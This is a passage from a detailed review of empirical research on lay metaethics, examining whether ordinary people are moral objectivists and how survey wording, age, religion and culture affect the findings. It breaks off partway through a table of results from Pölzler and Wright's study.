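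Moral objectivism does seem to be linked to intolerance. Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that people who regard a moral belief as objective are less open to disagreement about it and think worse of those who disagree. In *Should morality be abolished?*, Wright and Pölzler (2021) found support for the hypothesis that making moral judgements lowers people's tolerance only if they are realists about the issue. But relativism and tolerance don't imply each other, as Collier-Spruel and colleagues emphasize in *Relativism or tolerance?* (2019). An objectivist can believe that people have a right to be mistaken, and a relativist's own standards may require her to persecute dissenters.

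Participants may also have liked relativists partly because many participants were relativists themselves. The first three studies recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 40 per cent of its American workers are atheists or agnostics, compared with about 10 per cent of the American population, and less religious people tend to be less objectivist. In a religious community where everyone holds the same strict moral code, objectivists might make a better impression than relativists.

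### Pleasing a particular judge

Moss and colleagues next asked whether people would change their answers to make a good impression. They gave each of 352 American adults one of twelve moral issues and asked for an honest opinion on whether both sides could be correct. Participants then answered as they would if they wanted to look good to someone who agreed with them about the issue, and again for someone who disagreed.

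Participants gave more relativist answers when trying to look good to an opponent than to an ally. Compared with their honest answers, they moved towards objectivism for the ally and towards relativism for the opponent, and the move for the ally was nearly three times as large. When asked what matters for looking good, 67 per cent said that seeming tolerant was more important than seeming committed if the judge disagreed with them, compared with 21 per cent if the judge agreed.

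This shows that people know what impression each answer makes, but not that they care about the impression when they answer an ordinary survey, since here the researchers had told them to. People also seem to have considered what the judge believed. Participants who expected the judge to be a relativist mostly gave relativist answers, whether or not the judge was on their side.

The fifth study tested this directly with 1,094 American adults. Moss and colleagues told some participants that a future participant who agreed with them about the issue would read and rate their answers. Others were told that this reader would disagree with them, and a control group was told nothing about a reader. To make the threat of judgement realistic, the researchers had every participant first rate somebody else's answers in the same way. Only 7 per cent reported finding anything suspicious.

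The three groups gave relativist answers about equally often. If the groups were of equal size, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected. Moss and colleagues suggest that participants didn't much care what an anonymous stranger would think of them. They add that the researchers would see the answers in every group, and that participants who knew they would be rated may have been wary of seeming to pander.

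These explanations are reasonable, but the first creates a problem for the theory. Most of the evidence that people are objectivists about some issues and not others comes from surveys in which only a researcher sees the answers. If an anonymous reader is too weak an audience to influence people, the wish to impress an audience can't easily explain why their answers vary in those surveys. Moss and colleagues could reply that the theory doesn't require people to be calculating. People may sincerely adopt whichever view is well received in their society and keep it when nobody is watching.

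### Telling the explanations apart

The three main explanations overlap. Moss and colleagues can explain the effect of consensus by saying that when almost everyone agrees with you, you have many allies to impress and few opponents to offend. They can explain the effect of conversation by saying that people want to seem tolerant towards a partner and firm towards a rival. Ayars and Nichols can explain the last study of Moss and colleagues at least as well. Its participants learned that half of the people would get a reader who agreed with them and half a reader who disagreed, so they could not infer from the reader's opinion what most people think. Someone weighing evidence should therefore have given the same answer to either reader.

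None of these explanations fits the experiment with the two thieves well. Don's age isn't evidence about whether stealing is wrong for everyone, and participants weren't arguing with anybody. Perhaps those who wanted to punish him also wanted to show that they took theft seriously, but Rose and Nichols did not test this.

Researchers could separate the explanations by hiding participants' answers from everyone. If competitive conversation makes people objectivists by changing their mindset, the effect should remain in private, but it should fade if they were only trying to seem firm to a rival. Privacy is a less decisive test of the signalling theory, because people who have sincerely adopted the popular view would express it in private too. To test whether the reasons people heard were responsible, researchers could give transcripts of the conversations to people who had not taken part.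 If the reasons were responsible, readers should change their answers about as much as the speakers did.

A better test would vary where the agreement comes from. Researchers could tell every participant that nine in ten people in a distant country condemn some act. Half the participants would then hear that the country's villages had reached this opinion without any contact with one another, and the other half that everyone had learned it from the same schoolbook. The level of agreement is the same in both cases, so the signalling theory gives no reason to expect different answers, even if participants have made the popular view their own. Nor does the mindset explanation, because nobody is arguing. But if participants treat agreement as evidence, they should be more objectivist after hearing about the isolated villages, because independent agreement is stronger evidence than opinions learned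 from a single source.

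## Comparisons between ages, personalities and countries

Experimenters can change the characters in a scenario, but they can't change a participant's age, religiousness or nationality. To find out whether these traits matter, they have to compare people who already differ, and people who differ in one way usually differ in several. Pensioners and students, for example, differ in age but also in schooling and often in religion, so a gap between their answers could have more than one cause.

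### Do children start out as objectivists?

Brink wrote that we begin as tacit realists about ethics, meaning before we encounter any philosophical objections. Developmental psychologists have tested a similar claim, that children start as objectivists and learn relativism later.

Nichols and Trisha Folds-Bennett (2003) interviewed children aged four to six. As Pölzler describes the procedure, when a child agreed that grapes are yummy, the interviewer said that some people don't like them and asked whether grapes are yummy "for some people" or "for real". The interviewer then asked whether grapes were yummy long ago, before there were any people. Children answered the same questions about moral statements, such as the claim that it is good for one monkey to help another that is hurt. They treated goodness as less dependent on people's preferences than yumminess or fun, and Nichols and Folds-Bennett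 concluded that children are moral objectivists.

Pölzler thinks the interviews provide no reliable evidence about realism. A child might take "for real" to mean that everybody likes grapes, and might answer the question about the distant past by imagining herself there, eating them. Even a child who understood that question would only be saying whether goodness holds at all times, which is a matter of scope rather than realism. This seems slightly too harsh. Whatever the children took the questions to mean, they answered them differently for monkeys and grapes, so they apparently don't think of goodness as a kind of yumminess. That counts against the crudest subjectivism, but not against more sophisticated theories on which goodness depends on somebody's response.

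Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues (2004) asked five-, seven- and nine-year-olds about two children who disagree over whether it is okay to hit and kick other children. All the five- and seven-year-olds and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds said that only one of the two was right. Pölzler objects, as he did to Goodwin and Darley's disagreement task, that a cultural relativist would also say one of them was wrong, because drawings showed the two children standing face to face. The study also can't show that people become less objectivist as they grow up, because it asked only about hitting and kicking, and adults too are at their most objectivist about unprovoked violence.

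In *Can only one person be right?*, Heiphetz and Young (2016) made a fairer comparison by asking children and adults the same questions, about both controversial and widely shared moral beliefs. According to Pölzler and Wright's review, the children were more objectivist than the adults, but the review also includes this study among those in which people's answers varied considerably from one issue to another.

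Schmidt, Gonzalez-Cabrera and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, adapted the design of Sarkissian and colleagues for 136 children aged four, six and nine. The children watched two parties disagree about whether an act was wrong. The party who condemned the act always belonged to the children's own group. The party who thought it was okay was sometimes from the same group and sometimes an extraterrestrial with a different background and preferences. Nine-year-olds were more likely to say that both could be right when the dissenter was the extraterrestrial, but younger children were not. The nine-year-olds showed no such difference when the dispute concerned physical laws, so they weren't simply being polite to the extraterrestrial.

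Schmidt and colleagues infer that young children are often objectivists and begin to temper this with relativism by early school age. Something does seem to change between six and nine, but it may not be the children's view of morality. A nine-year-old may just be better than a four-year-old at working out what an alien would fail to grasp about being hurt. Sousa and colleagues found that adults' relativism about an alien largely disappeared when the alien could feel and understand pain. The comparison with physical laws doesn't rule out this explanation, because whether an alien feels pain has no bearing on whether it is right about physics. Researchers could test the explanation by telling nine-year-olds that the alien feels pain just as they do.

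Even if small children are objectivists, objectivism may not be innate. Michael Ruse and Joyce have argued that evolution favoured people who regarded their obligations as objective, because such people were more likely to meet them and so to cooperate. Early objectivism would fit that account, but it would fit equally well if children picked it up from adults who say "Hitting is wrong" and hardly ever add "by our standards". Each of these studies also compared different children at each age, so none of them tracked how the same child's views changed.

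### Older and younger adults

In two studies reported in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan*, Sackris and Beebe (2016) found that younger participants attributed less objectivity to ethical statements than older participants did. (Women also attributed slightly less than men.) The age difference counts against the idea that people learn relativism and then keep it, since older adults would then be at least as relativist as younger ones. Stich, Rose and Machery report in *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy* that objectivism was lowest in the late teens and early adulthood. Together with the studies of children, these findings suggest a dip in early adulthood more than a steady decline with age. But the evidence on adults conflicts, since Pölzler and Wright found a different pattern in their own survey.

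The dip would help to explain a disagreement among philosophers. Frank Jackson claimed that ordinary people are objectivists. Stich and Weinberg replied in 2001 that they couldn't help "wondering whether Jackson ever talks to undergraduates", because so many of their own undergraduates claimed to be relativists. Philosophers meet undergraduates more often than any other non-philosophers, and if Sackris and Beebe are right, undergraduates are near the age at which people are least objectivist.

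They may also stay that way. A survey carried out in a single year can't distinguish people who became objectivists as they aged from people who grew up in a more objectivist period and never changed. Age differences in other moral judgements sometimes reflect generation. Stich and colleagues cite research by Ivar Hannikainen and others (2018), which found that millennials are more willing than people born earlier to accept sacrificing one person to save several, and attributed this to generation. To separate the two explanations for objectivism, researchers would have to question the same people again decades later, or question new twenty-year-olds every ten years.

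### Open minds and religious beliefs

Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely (2008) used a standard questionnaire to measure openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas and unfamiliar ways of living. They then described two characters who disagree about whether an act was morally bad. According to Knobe's essay for the National Humanities Center, participants as a whole leaned neither way on whether one character must be wrong, but the more open they were, the more likely they were to say that neither need be. Goodwin and Darley (2009) reported a similar association, and found that people who were better at considering alternative possibilities also gave more relativist answers.

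A well-known puzzle tests this ability. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't, but we don't know whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Many people reply that we can't tell.

Knobe takes such results to support his view that people become relativists by considering other perspectives. He may be right, but people who are good at finding possibilities are also good at finding a reading of the story on which both characters are right, such as one where a character is thinking of self-defence. They would then give the relativist answer without being relativists. Openness may also lead people to go to university, travel or leave their childhood religion, and any of these could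 explain their answers instead.

Religion is the best-known correlate of objectivism. Goodwin and Darley found that students who grounded morality in God tended to be more objectivist, and Pölzler and Wright report several further results. People who believe in a punishing God tend to be more objectivist than people who believe in a loving one. In some experiments, reminding participants of God made them more objectivist, and in others, encouraging objectivism strengthened their belief in God. The influence may run both ways, though Pölzler and Wright are less confident that experiments of this kind will replicate than that the surveys will.

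Religious believers can also be hard to classify. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong only because God forbids it is not an objectivist in the philosophers' sense, since she thinks its wrongness depends on a mind. The disagreement task can't distinguish her from an objectivist, because she too will say that anyone who approves of stealing is mistaken. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), Pölzler and Wright offered dependence on God as an answer separate from realism. People with stronger religious beliefs still tended to be more objectivist, which suggests that misclassification doesn't fully explain the association between religion and objectivism.

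### China, Poland and Ecuador

Sarkissian suspected that English speakers sound like objectivists because belief in a God who lays down the moral law has long been part of their cultures. Comparing countries with different religious histories is one way to test this. *Moral objectivism in cross-cultural perspective* (Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues, 2015) reports that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants attributed objectivity to ethical statements in very similar patterns. The strength of participants' opinions, the level of agreement in their society and their age all affected their answers.

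Poland and Ecuador are largely Catholic, but China is not. If objectivism came mainly from belief in a divine lawgiver, the Chinese participants should have stood out, and they didn't. This counts against religion as the main explanation, though religion can still explain differences between people within a country.

Similar answers from different countries are easier to interpret than differences, which could come from anything that distinguishes the samples. When Sarkissian and colleagues repeated their first study in Singapore, the alien affected students' answers less than it had in New York. Singaporean culture could explain this, but so could the students' different universities, courses and reasons for taking part.

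### Disagreeing about cases

Most cross-cultural research concerns first-order moral judgements, especially about runaway trolleys. In the switch version, a bystander can divert a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large person into its path. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Bago and colleagues found people in all 45 countries they studied more willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Approval rates can still vary widely between groups. Stich and colleagues cite a comparison in which 83 per cent of Tibetan Buddhist monks and 64 per cent of lay Tibetans approved of pushing the large person, compared with less than 15 per cent of American laypeople.

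None of this shows whether anyone is an objectivist, since a monk and an American who disagree about the footbridge may each be certain that the other is mistaken. Stich and colleagues doubt that it even shows that the two accept different moral principles, because they might share a principle and disagree about what death is like for the victim. Brandt compared his Hopi informants' judgements with those he expected of white Americans, looked hard for non-moral disagreements of this kind, and found none that would explain the differences. Kaiping Peng and colleagues also found none when Chinese and American participants disagreed about framing an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Few later researchers have checked for such disagreements.

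Another finding looks closer to relativism. In *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that adults in five small-scale societies and two large ones tended to judge a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. Critics replied that most participants had not softened their judgements at all. Even softer judgements would not amount to relativism, because people may feel less strongly about a remote murder without thinking that remoteness makes it less wrong. Softening a judgement because a local authority approves is more suggestive of relativism, since the person judging then treats somebody's opinion as relevant to how wrong the act was.

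### "True" and "moral" in translation

Surveys seldom ask whether morality is "objective", a word that would be as technical in Polish as in English. They ask whether a statement is true or who is mistaken, so comparisons between countries depend on how well these everyday words translate.

Reuter, in *The Ambiguity of 'True' in English, German, and Chinese*, found that native speakers of all three languages can take "It is true that Tom is at the party" to mean either that Tom really is there or that he is there according to what somebody believes. Someone who calls "Robbery is wrong" true in the second sense may mean only that it fits her own beliefs, which a subjectivist could also say. Researchers often check a translation by having a second person translate it back into the original language, but this would not expose the problem, because the Chinese word has the same ambiguity as the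 English one.

The word "moral" raises a different problem, because its nearest equivalent in another language may cover different acts. According to *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries*, standard assumptions in moral psychology may not apply outside the West, and relationships between people strongly shape moral concepts in China, Japan and South Korea. When other researchers asked Chinese participants about norm violations, the best predictor of a strong conviction was whether the act seemed uncultured (the Chinese term for "cultured" is *wenming*), ahead of whether it seemed harmful or unfair.

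Goodwin and Darley classed wearing a bathrobe to a seminar as a breach of convention, but a Chinese participant might reasonably place it closer to the moral wrongs because it is uncultured. Wright and her colleagues dealt with such differences by letting participants decide which statements were moral. This helps less in a comparison between countries, because participants would be sorting the statements by the word "moral", whose translation is in doubt.

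### Who fills in the questionnaires

Much of the early research relied on American students, who Pölzler and Wright note tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal than other people. Many later researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, whose American workers are much less religious than Americans overall. If younger and less religious people give fewer objectivist answers, both kinds of sample probably understate how objectivist Americans are.

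The error from religion alone need not be large. Suppose a third of a country's people didn't base their moral beliefs on God, a third did but thought there could be right and wrong without God, and a third denied or doubted this. If each group answered as the corresponding participants did in Goodwin and Darley's first two experiments, the country's average would be only about 0.15 points higher than the participants' on the scale from 1 to 3. But only twelve participants belonged to the last group, which is too few to represent a third of a country.

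The choice of statements also limits the results. Pölzler and Wright point out that researchers have mostly asked whether general kinds of action are right or wrong. They have seldom asked whether a particular person was cruel or a particular decision unjust, though people often make such judgements.

Comparisons between countries can suffer from a subtler form of selection. People with more formal education tend to be culturally closer to Americans wherever they live, so samples recruited through universities or websites may resemble each other more than the countries do. The similar patterns in China, Poland and Ecuador would be more convincing if they also appeared among people with little schooling. Fessler and colleagues recruited beyond universities and the internet, but they asked how bad an act was, so their results don't show whether the people who condemned it thought that anyone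 who disagreed must be mistaken.

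## What participants took the questions to mean

Even a survey of people of every age in every country would fail to measure objectivism if the participants were answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. It would lack construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what researchers want it to capture. Bush and Moss think existing studies of lay metaethics generally lack it, and some of their best evidence comes from a question unrelated to morality.

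### Caesar's wine

Sackris and Beebe questioned about 2,500 people aged 12 to 88 on facts as well as morals. One statement was that Julius Caesar did not drink wine on his 21st birthday. Participants were asked whether, if someone disagreed with them about this, both people could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. Nobody knows whether Caesar drank wine that day, but he either did or didn't, so one of the two must be mistaken. Yet Bush and Moss point out that 45 per cent of the American participants said both could be correct. When Beebe and other colleagues asked similar questions abroad, 53 per cent gave that answer in China, 48 per cent in Poland and 53 per cent in Ecuador.

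Participants also said that both sides could be correct about other factual statements. Of the participants, 44 per cent said so about whether the number of stars in the universe is even, 61 per cent about whether humans are the main cause of global warming, and 75 per cent about whether exercise usually helps people lose weight. But only 8 per cent said so about whether New York City is further north than Los Angeles.

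A few people may really be relativists about the past, but Nichols's studies suggest that they are rare. Beebe (2015), in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics*, considers likelier explanations. Participants may not have thought through what their answer implied. Some may have had exceptions in mind, since a person who exercises and then overeats won't lose weight. Or they may have been judging the evidence, which is conclusive about New York and non-existent about Caesar's birthday. Exceptions could explain the answers about exercise, but a lack of evidence better explains the answers about the number of stars, since that number is either even or odd.

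Uncertainty could lead people to the relativist answer because "both could be right" has two meanings. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and Ann says it shows heads while Bob says it shows tails. Either could be right, but they can't both be right. Researchers want participants to say whether two opinions could be right together. A participant who is unsure which opinion is right may instead think the question is whether each has a chance of being right, and tick "It is possible for both of you to be correct".

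In *Children's Thinking About Diversity of Belief in the Early School Years* (2004), Wainryb, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 96 children aged five, seven and nine about disagreements, some of which concerned facts the children couldn't find out, such as why a dog hadn't eaten its food. According to Bush and Moss, 28 per cent of the five-year-olds, 41 per cent of the seven-year-olds and 66 per cent of the nine-year-olds appealed to uncertainty when they explained why both characters could be right. One child said, "They can both be right because there's no way to know for sure". Wainryb and colleagues counted "both are right" as a judgement of relativism, but this child meant that nobody could know who was right.

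If adults reason in the same way, uncertainty could also explain why people are more objectivist about issues on which they think everyone agrees. Moss (2017), in *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods*, reports that Goodwin and Darley found a correlation of 0.84 between perceived agreement and objectivism. People tend to be surer of a view that nobody disputes, so they would be less likely to say that the other side might be right. This explanation is simpler than Ayars and Nichols's because it doesn't require participants to reason about whether moral truth is universal.

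If participants take the question to be about how sure they are, some would be wrongly counted as objectivists and others as relativists. For example, a subjectivist who is sure that robbing banks is wrong would say that someone who disagrees with her must be mistaken, and so would be counted as an objectivist.

But uncertainty can't explain everything. Goodwin and Darley's students agreed almost as strongly that giving to charity is good as they did that robbing a bank is bad, yet far fewer of them called the statement about charity true. Beebe suggests that because people can meet a duty to give in many ways, participants may have imagined a dispute about how much to give or to whom. Uncertainty also doesn't easily explain the studies with the alien judge, since participants who read about the alien were presumably as sure that the stabbing was wrong as those who read about Sam.

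### Seven misreadings or forty-four

Goodwin and Darley knew that participants might misunderstand the disagreement task, so they asked participants why they thought the other person disagreed. They excluded 7 of the 102 responses because those participants had not taken the disagreement to be genuine. Bush and Moss later recoded 100 of these explanations and judged that 41 per cent showed the intended reading, 44 per cent showed some other reading, and 15 per cent were unclear.

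An explanation counted as showing the intended reading if it attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as in "the other person may have different values than I do". Many participants who failed this test assumed that the other person was thinking of a special case. One guessed that anyone who denied the bank robbery was wrong must have had extreme circumstances in mind. Such a participant could say that neither person was mistaken simply because the two were thinking of different robberies.

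The coding looks strict in places. One participant wrote that the other person had "clearly misplaced his or her conscience". Bush and Moss classed this kind of answer as unclear, because someone might share our moral beliefs and fail to apply them on one occasion. Most readers would probably take it as a remark about a person with bad values. If all the unclear answers showed the intended reading, the share of answers showing it would rise from 41 to 56 per cent. The percentages also come from coding by Bush alone, who had a hypothesis to defend. Results from independent coders who didn't know the hypothesis would have been more convincing.

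Even so, 44 doubtful explanations are far more than 7. How much they distort the results depends on how those participants answered the main question. Someone who imagined special circumstances and still said that the other person was surely mistaken was not wrongly counted as a relativist. Some participants may also have thought of special circumstances only when the researchers asked them to explain a disagreement that made no sense to them. Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, so it was sensible for them to guess that there had been a misunderstanding.

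In another respect the coding was lenient, since people can understand that the other person has different values and still misunderstand what "mistaken" means in the question. Moss argues that a written comment can reveal a misunderstanding but can seldom rule one out. For example, someone who writes that there is only one moral truth and stealing is always wrong looks like an objectivist, but she may only be condemning theft, or she may be a relativist thinking of her own community.

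Moss has the same doubt about the comments that Wright and her colleagues collected, which seemed to match participants' answers. The researchers took "human life is sacred" as objectivist, but a subjectivist who valued life highly could write it too. They took "it would be up to the person" as relativist, but people also say this about decisions that someone has to make before the right answer is clear. If Moss is right, the match between comments and answers is weaker evidence than it seemed that participants understood the questions.

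### "Objective" in participants' own words

In their experiments on cooperative and competitive conversation, Matthew Fisher and his colleagues avoided the disagreement task and asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether there was "an objectively true answer" to a moral question. To find out how people understand that wording, Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults to explain what it means to say that moral truth is objective. They looked for answers that mentioned independence from what anyone thinks.

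Bush at first accepted 7 of the 57 answers. After the two researchers discussed the cases they disagreed on, Bush accepted 3 (5 per cent) and Moss accepted none. Each judged that more than three quarters of the answers gave the word some other meaning, and that the rest were unclear. Their final codings matched for 52 of the 57 answers.

According to Bush and Moss, 23 participants (40 per cent) described something closer to relativism, or to the fact that people's moral beliefs vary. One gave the variety of people's moral views as the reason why moral truth is objective. Others said that "objective" meant judging without bias, which Bush and Moss acknowledge is an ordinary meaning of the word.

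The figures of 5 and 0 per cent underestimate how many people grasp the idea of mind-independence. One of the answers that Bush accepted at first was "it means it's a fact, not an opinion". Bush and Moss later doubted it because relativists also think there are moral facts. That is true, but few people who haven't studied philosophy could explain mind-independence any better. Still, even if we count the seven answers that Bush first accepted and the nine that Bush found unclear, the total is only 28 per cent.

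These results count mainly against the few studies that use the word "objective" without explaining it. The 57 participants also had to define the word, and people who use a word competently may still define it badly, as Cullity's example of whales and fish suggests. But Fisher's participants had to apply the word, and if 40 per cent of them took it to mean roughly the opposite of what the researchers intended, their ratings are hard to interpret. Random misunderstanding would tend to hide a difference between cooperative and competitive conversations rather than create one, so something probably did change, though it may not have been people's view of whether moral truth is objective.

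Bush and Moss found similar trouble with questionnaires that ask how far people agree with general statements. One item reads, "What is moral varies on the basis of context and society." A realist could agree, because societies have different moral codes and a gesture that is insulting in one country may be harmless in another. Another item is the claim that no ethical principles are so important that they should be part of any code of ethics. Participants often took this to be about whether societies should write their principles down, and one replied that written rights are harder to violate.

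### Faults in the questions

Pölzler examined the published questions themselves and drew up nine guidelines for better ones. The table groups the problems that led him to them.

| Problem | Example question | Why the answer may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The answers leave out a view | Can both of you be correct, or must one of you be mistaken? | A non-cognitivist thinks that neither person can be correct or mistaken, and has to choose an answer she rejects |
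| The question is about a neighbouring issue | Before there were people, was it good for one monkey to help another? | The answer concerns when something is good, not whether its goodness depends on minds |
| The question invites a moral verdict | Is Fred right, because it is not okay to hit people just because you feel like it? | A relativist may say yes simply because she disapproves of hitting |
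| The question invites a report of confidence | Is the other person "surely mistaken"? | Someone may say yes because she is certain, whatever she thinks makes moral statements true |
| The instructions teach a theory | Is a moral statement like "Riding on the roller coaster at Eliches is awesome!", an example of a remark that is neither true nor false? | All the examples of such remarks are evaluations, so participants may conclude that no evaluation can be true |
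| The researchers assume too much about participants | Can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true? | Some people may use "true" only to repeat a claim, and others may have no view |

Pölzler thinks a question about a neighbouring issue is faulty however participants understand it, because the answer implies nothing about realism. Most of the other problems matter only if enough participants respond in the way he fears. Two reviewers of Beebe's paper made a similar point when they complained that he had criticized other people's questions without collecting any data. Beebe replied that whether a question captures a concept is a theoretical matter. He is right that we can see an ambiguity without running a study. But only a study can show how many people take the question in the unintended way, and that number determines how much of a survey we can trust.

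Some evidence suggests that leaving out a view matters. In a telephone survey across the United States, Beebe and Sackris asked about seven moral claims, such as that it is wrong to eat meat. Participants could say that one belief was true and the other false, or that both were true, but also that both were false, or that neither was true or false. Among those who didn't give the objectivist answer, the most popular answer was that neither was true or false. Some of them may have been non-cognitivists. Others may have meant that meat-eating isn't a black-and-white issue.

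Pölzler ends by proposing his own question. One person judges that an act is wrong, and another judges that it is not the case that the act is wrong. Participants can say that one is right and the other wrong, that both are right, that both are wrong, or that neither is right or wrong. Pölzler would then ask what they mean by "right", why they chose their answer, and in some cases what they would say about two people from different cultures. This is a clear improvement, but one category seems mistaken. He expects error theorists to say that both people are wrong. An error theorist thinks that no act is morally wrong, so if she takes the wording literally, she should say that the second person is right and the first is wrong. Pölzler's scheme would then count her as a possible realist.

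### Letting people answer at length

Moss concludes that researchers should talk to participants, and proposes semi-structured interviews of up to an hour, in which the interviewer has some prepared questions but can follow up on whatever the participant says. The interviewer might ask for examples of moral issues and how the participant would respond to people who disagreed about them. If the participant says "I'm certain that's true, but that's just my opinion", the interviewer can ask what they mean by "opinion". The participant can also ask for clarification, for example about what the interviewer means by "mistaken".

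Open questions would also remove a bias towards truth-aptness. Surveys describe moral remarks as "statements" and "judgements", and moral disputes as "disagreements". Moss thinks this vocabulary steers people away from a non-cognitivist understanding of morality.

Kauppinen's philosopher points out inconsistencies until the participant reaches a considered view. Moss's interviewer would not do this, because Moss wants to know how people think and talk now, even if their thinking is confused. He admits that follow-up questions can still influence someone who has never considered the subject, and that an interviewer who keeps every question vague may learn nothing relevant. He also expects researchers to disagree about what participants mean, so he asks them to publish long quotations in context and argue for their interpretations. He seems right to expect disagreement, since he and Bush coded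 the same short answers differently.

Interviews are a good way to find misunderstandings that nobody has foreseen, but a poor way to find out how common a view is, because each takes a long time and interviewers don't ask everyone the same questions. Researchers could use them to learn how people misread a question, then reword it for a large survey. Sarkissian and colleagues tried to rule out one misreading with surveys alone, and found that students distinguished incorrect beliefs from unreasonable ones. Moss replies that students may have read the two questions differently and still misunderstood both.

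### People with no view

Perhaps participants have no view about moral realism, in which case better questions would not uncover one. The philosopher Neil Sinclair, whom Pölzler quotes, imagines questioning a woman on the Clapham omnibus. She will readily say that recreational torture is wrong, but if we ask whether her judgement represents moral reality, Sinclair expects "an uncomprehending silence".

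Several philosophers had already doubted that ordinary people hold a consistent position. Moss cites Don Loeb, who suggested that people may have conflicting commitments about the same moral statement, and Michael Gill, who suggested that their commitments may be indeterminate. Both suggestions differ from metaethical pluralism, because a pluralist has a definite view about robbery and a different one about abortion.

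*Schrödinger's Categories* (Bush 2023), a doctoral dissertation in psychology at Cornell University, argues that lay metaethics is indeterminate, meaning that many people are neither objectivists nor relativists until a researcher makes them choose. Bush's curriculum vitae (2024) lists no journal article drawn from the dissertation.

The indeterminacy claim is stronger than the 2020 paper's claim, and the evidence of misreading doesn't establish it. People who misread a question may still have a view that a better question would reveal. Many participants gave the wrong answer about Caesar's wine, but that doesn't show that they have no view on whether historical events really happened.

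Goodwin and Darley's data raise the same problem. In their second experiment, about one in ten ethical answers were mixed, meaning that the participant gave an objectivist answer on one task but not on the other. Moss notes that mixed answers were even more common for statements about facts, taste and convention, reaching 27 per cent. Few people can be undecided about whether geography is a matter of fact, so at least some of the mixed answers probably came from trouble with the questions rather than from conflicting commitments.

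Pölzler suggests measuring how quickly and confidently people answer, assuming that those who have a view will be quicker and surer. This would not be enough, because someone can misread a question quickly and confidently. Researchers could also explain the difference between "either could be right" and "both are right", check that participants understand it by asking about Caesar, and then ask about the same moral issue in several ways. If people's answers still depended on the wording, the case for indeterminacy would be much stronger.

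### Holding a view without being able to state it

Bush and Moss require that participants interpret the questions in metaethical terms. Defenders of the surveys could reply that this requirement is too strict. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", although few could state the rule. Brink thinks people are realists in a similarly tacit way, and a tacit realist might have nothing useful to write in a comment box.

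The underlying distinction is also not too difficult for people without philosophical training. Most of them could follow Joyce's contrast between what a diamond is made of and what it is worth. In a 2009 survey, 14.8 per cent of professional philosophers said they were insufficiently familiar with a standard metaethical dispute, the one between moral internalism and externalism, and Moss takes this as a reason to doubt that other people can answer metaethical questions. But people can recognize a distinction in an example without knowing the terms for it.

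A tacit commitment has to show in people's behaviour, however. Linguists can tell that people follow a rule about the order of adjectives because people object when someone breaks it. An objection to a moral opinion is weaker evidence of a commitment. Moss observes that a woman who tells a man he is wrong to lie might be an objectivist, a relativist speaking to a member of her own community, or someone merely trying to change his behaviour. She might also have no commitment that settles which of these she is.

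The useful cases are ones where these people would react differently, such as a society that approves of cruelty. In experiments by Sousa and colleagues, most participants sided with an outsider who called the killing of an unattractive child "inherently wrong" whatever the local norms. This is some of the best evidence for a tacit commitment to objectivism, because participants didn't have to define anything. The critics' objection still applies, though, since some participants may have taken "inherently wrong" as an especially strong condemnation.

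Bush and Moss allow for a more modest lay view, in which people cannot separate whether a moral statement is objectively true from whether it is universally true, or whether it can be true at all, but can still say that some moral issues are more like whether the earth is flat and others more like whether chocolate is tasty. This could explain why people answer so differently about robbery and abortion. But a person could group robbery with the shape of the earth because everyone agrees about both, without having any view on whether robbery would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

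## Studies that explain the theories first or measure them indirectly

Researchers who suspect that participants misread their questions can explain the ideas first, or look for signs of people's commitments without asking about them directly. Pölzler and several colleagues have tried both. In most of their studies, fewer than half of the answers about moral issues were objectivist, though the share depended a good deal on the design.

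### A lesson before the questions

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright first explained to participants the difference between normative and metaethical sentences. Normative sentences, such as "Eating meat is morally wrong", express moral judgements. Metaethical sentences, such as "Gaining moral knowledge requires careful rational reflection", make claims about morality without praising or condemning anything. The researchers also asked participants to set aside their own moral views, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise, because these didn't matter for the study.

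Participants then took two checks. First they had to say what the difference was, and 97 per cent got this right. Then they had to sort 14 sentences into the two kinds. On the first attempt, 69 per cent of the online workers and 35 per cent of the students sorted every sentence correctly. Anyone who made a mistake read the lesson again and repeated the check.

The researchers started with 172 people from Mechanical Turk and the College of Charleston. They dropped 55 for failing attention checks, finishing in under 20 minutes when the average was 45, or copying their explanations from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 did two sets of tasks.

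The five abstract tasks concerned morality in general. In the theory task, participants chose among six descriptions of what people do when they call something right or wrong. In the metaphor task, they said whether moral facts are best thought of as discoveries, divine commandments, inventions of a culture, inventions of an individual or illusions. In the comparison task, they said what morality most resembles. In the truth task, they had a further lesson on what "truth-apt" means and then said whether moral sentences are truth-apt.

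The disagreement task added follow-up cases for participants who said that one of two people from the same culture must be wrong. In the second case, the two people came from different cultures and each agreed with the majority at home. Participants who gave the same answer again read a third case, in which God had given the two people different commands. Only those who said in all three cases that one person must be wrong counted as thinking that moral truth doesn't depend on anyone. The added cases answer the objection that a cultural relativist would also say that someone who disagrees with their own culture is mistaken.

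The table paraphrases the options in the comparison task and shows how many participants chose each. The last column gives the share who chose the same view in the theory task.

| Morality is most like | View | Comparison task | Theory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science or mathematics, where we discover facts we can't change | Moral truth depends on nobody | 10% | 20% |
| Religion, because God's will settles what is right | Moral truth depends on God | 11% | 12% |
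| Social conventions, because each culture settles what is right | Relativism | 46% | 27% |
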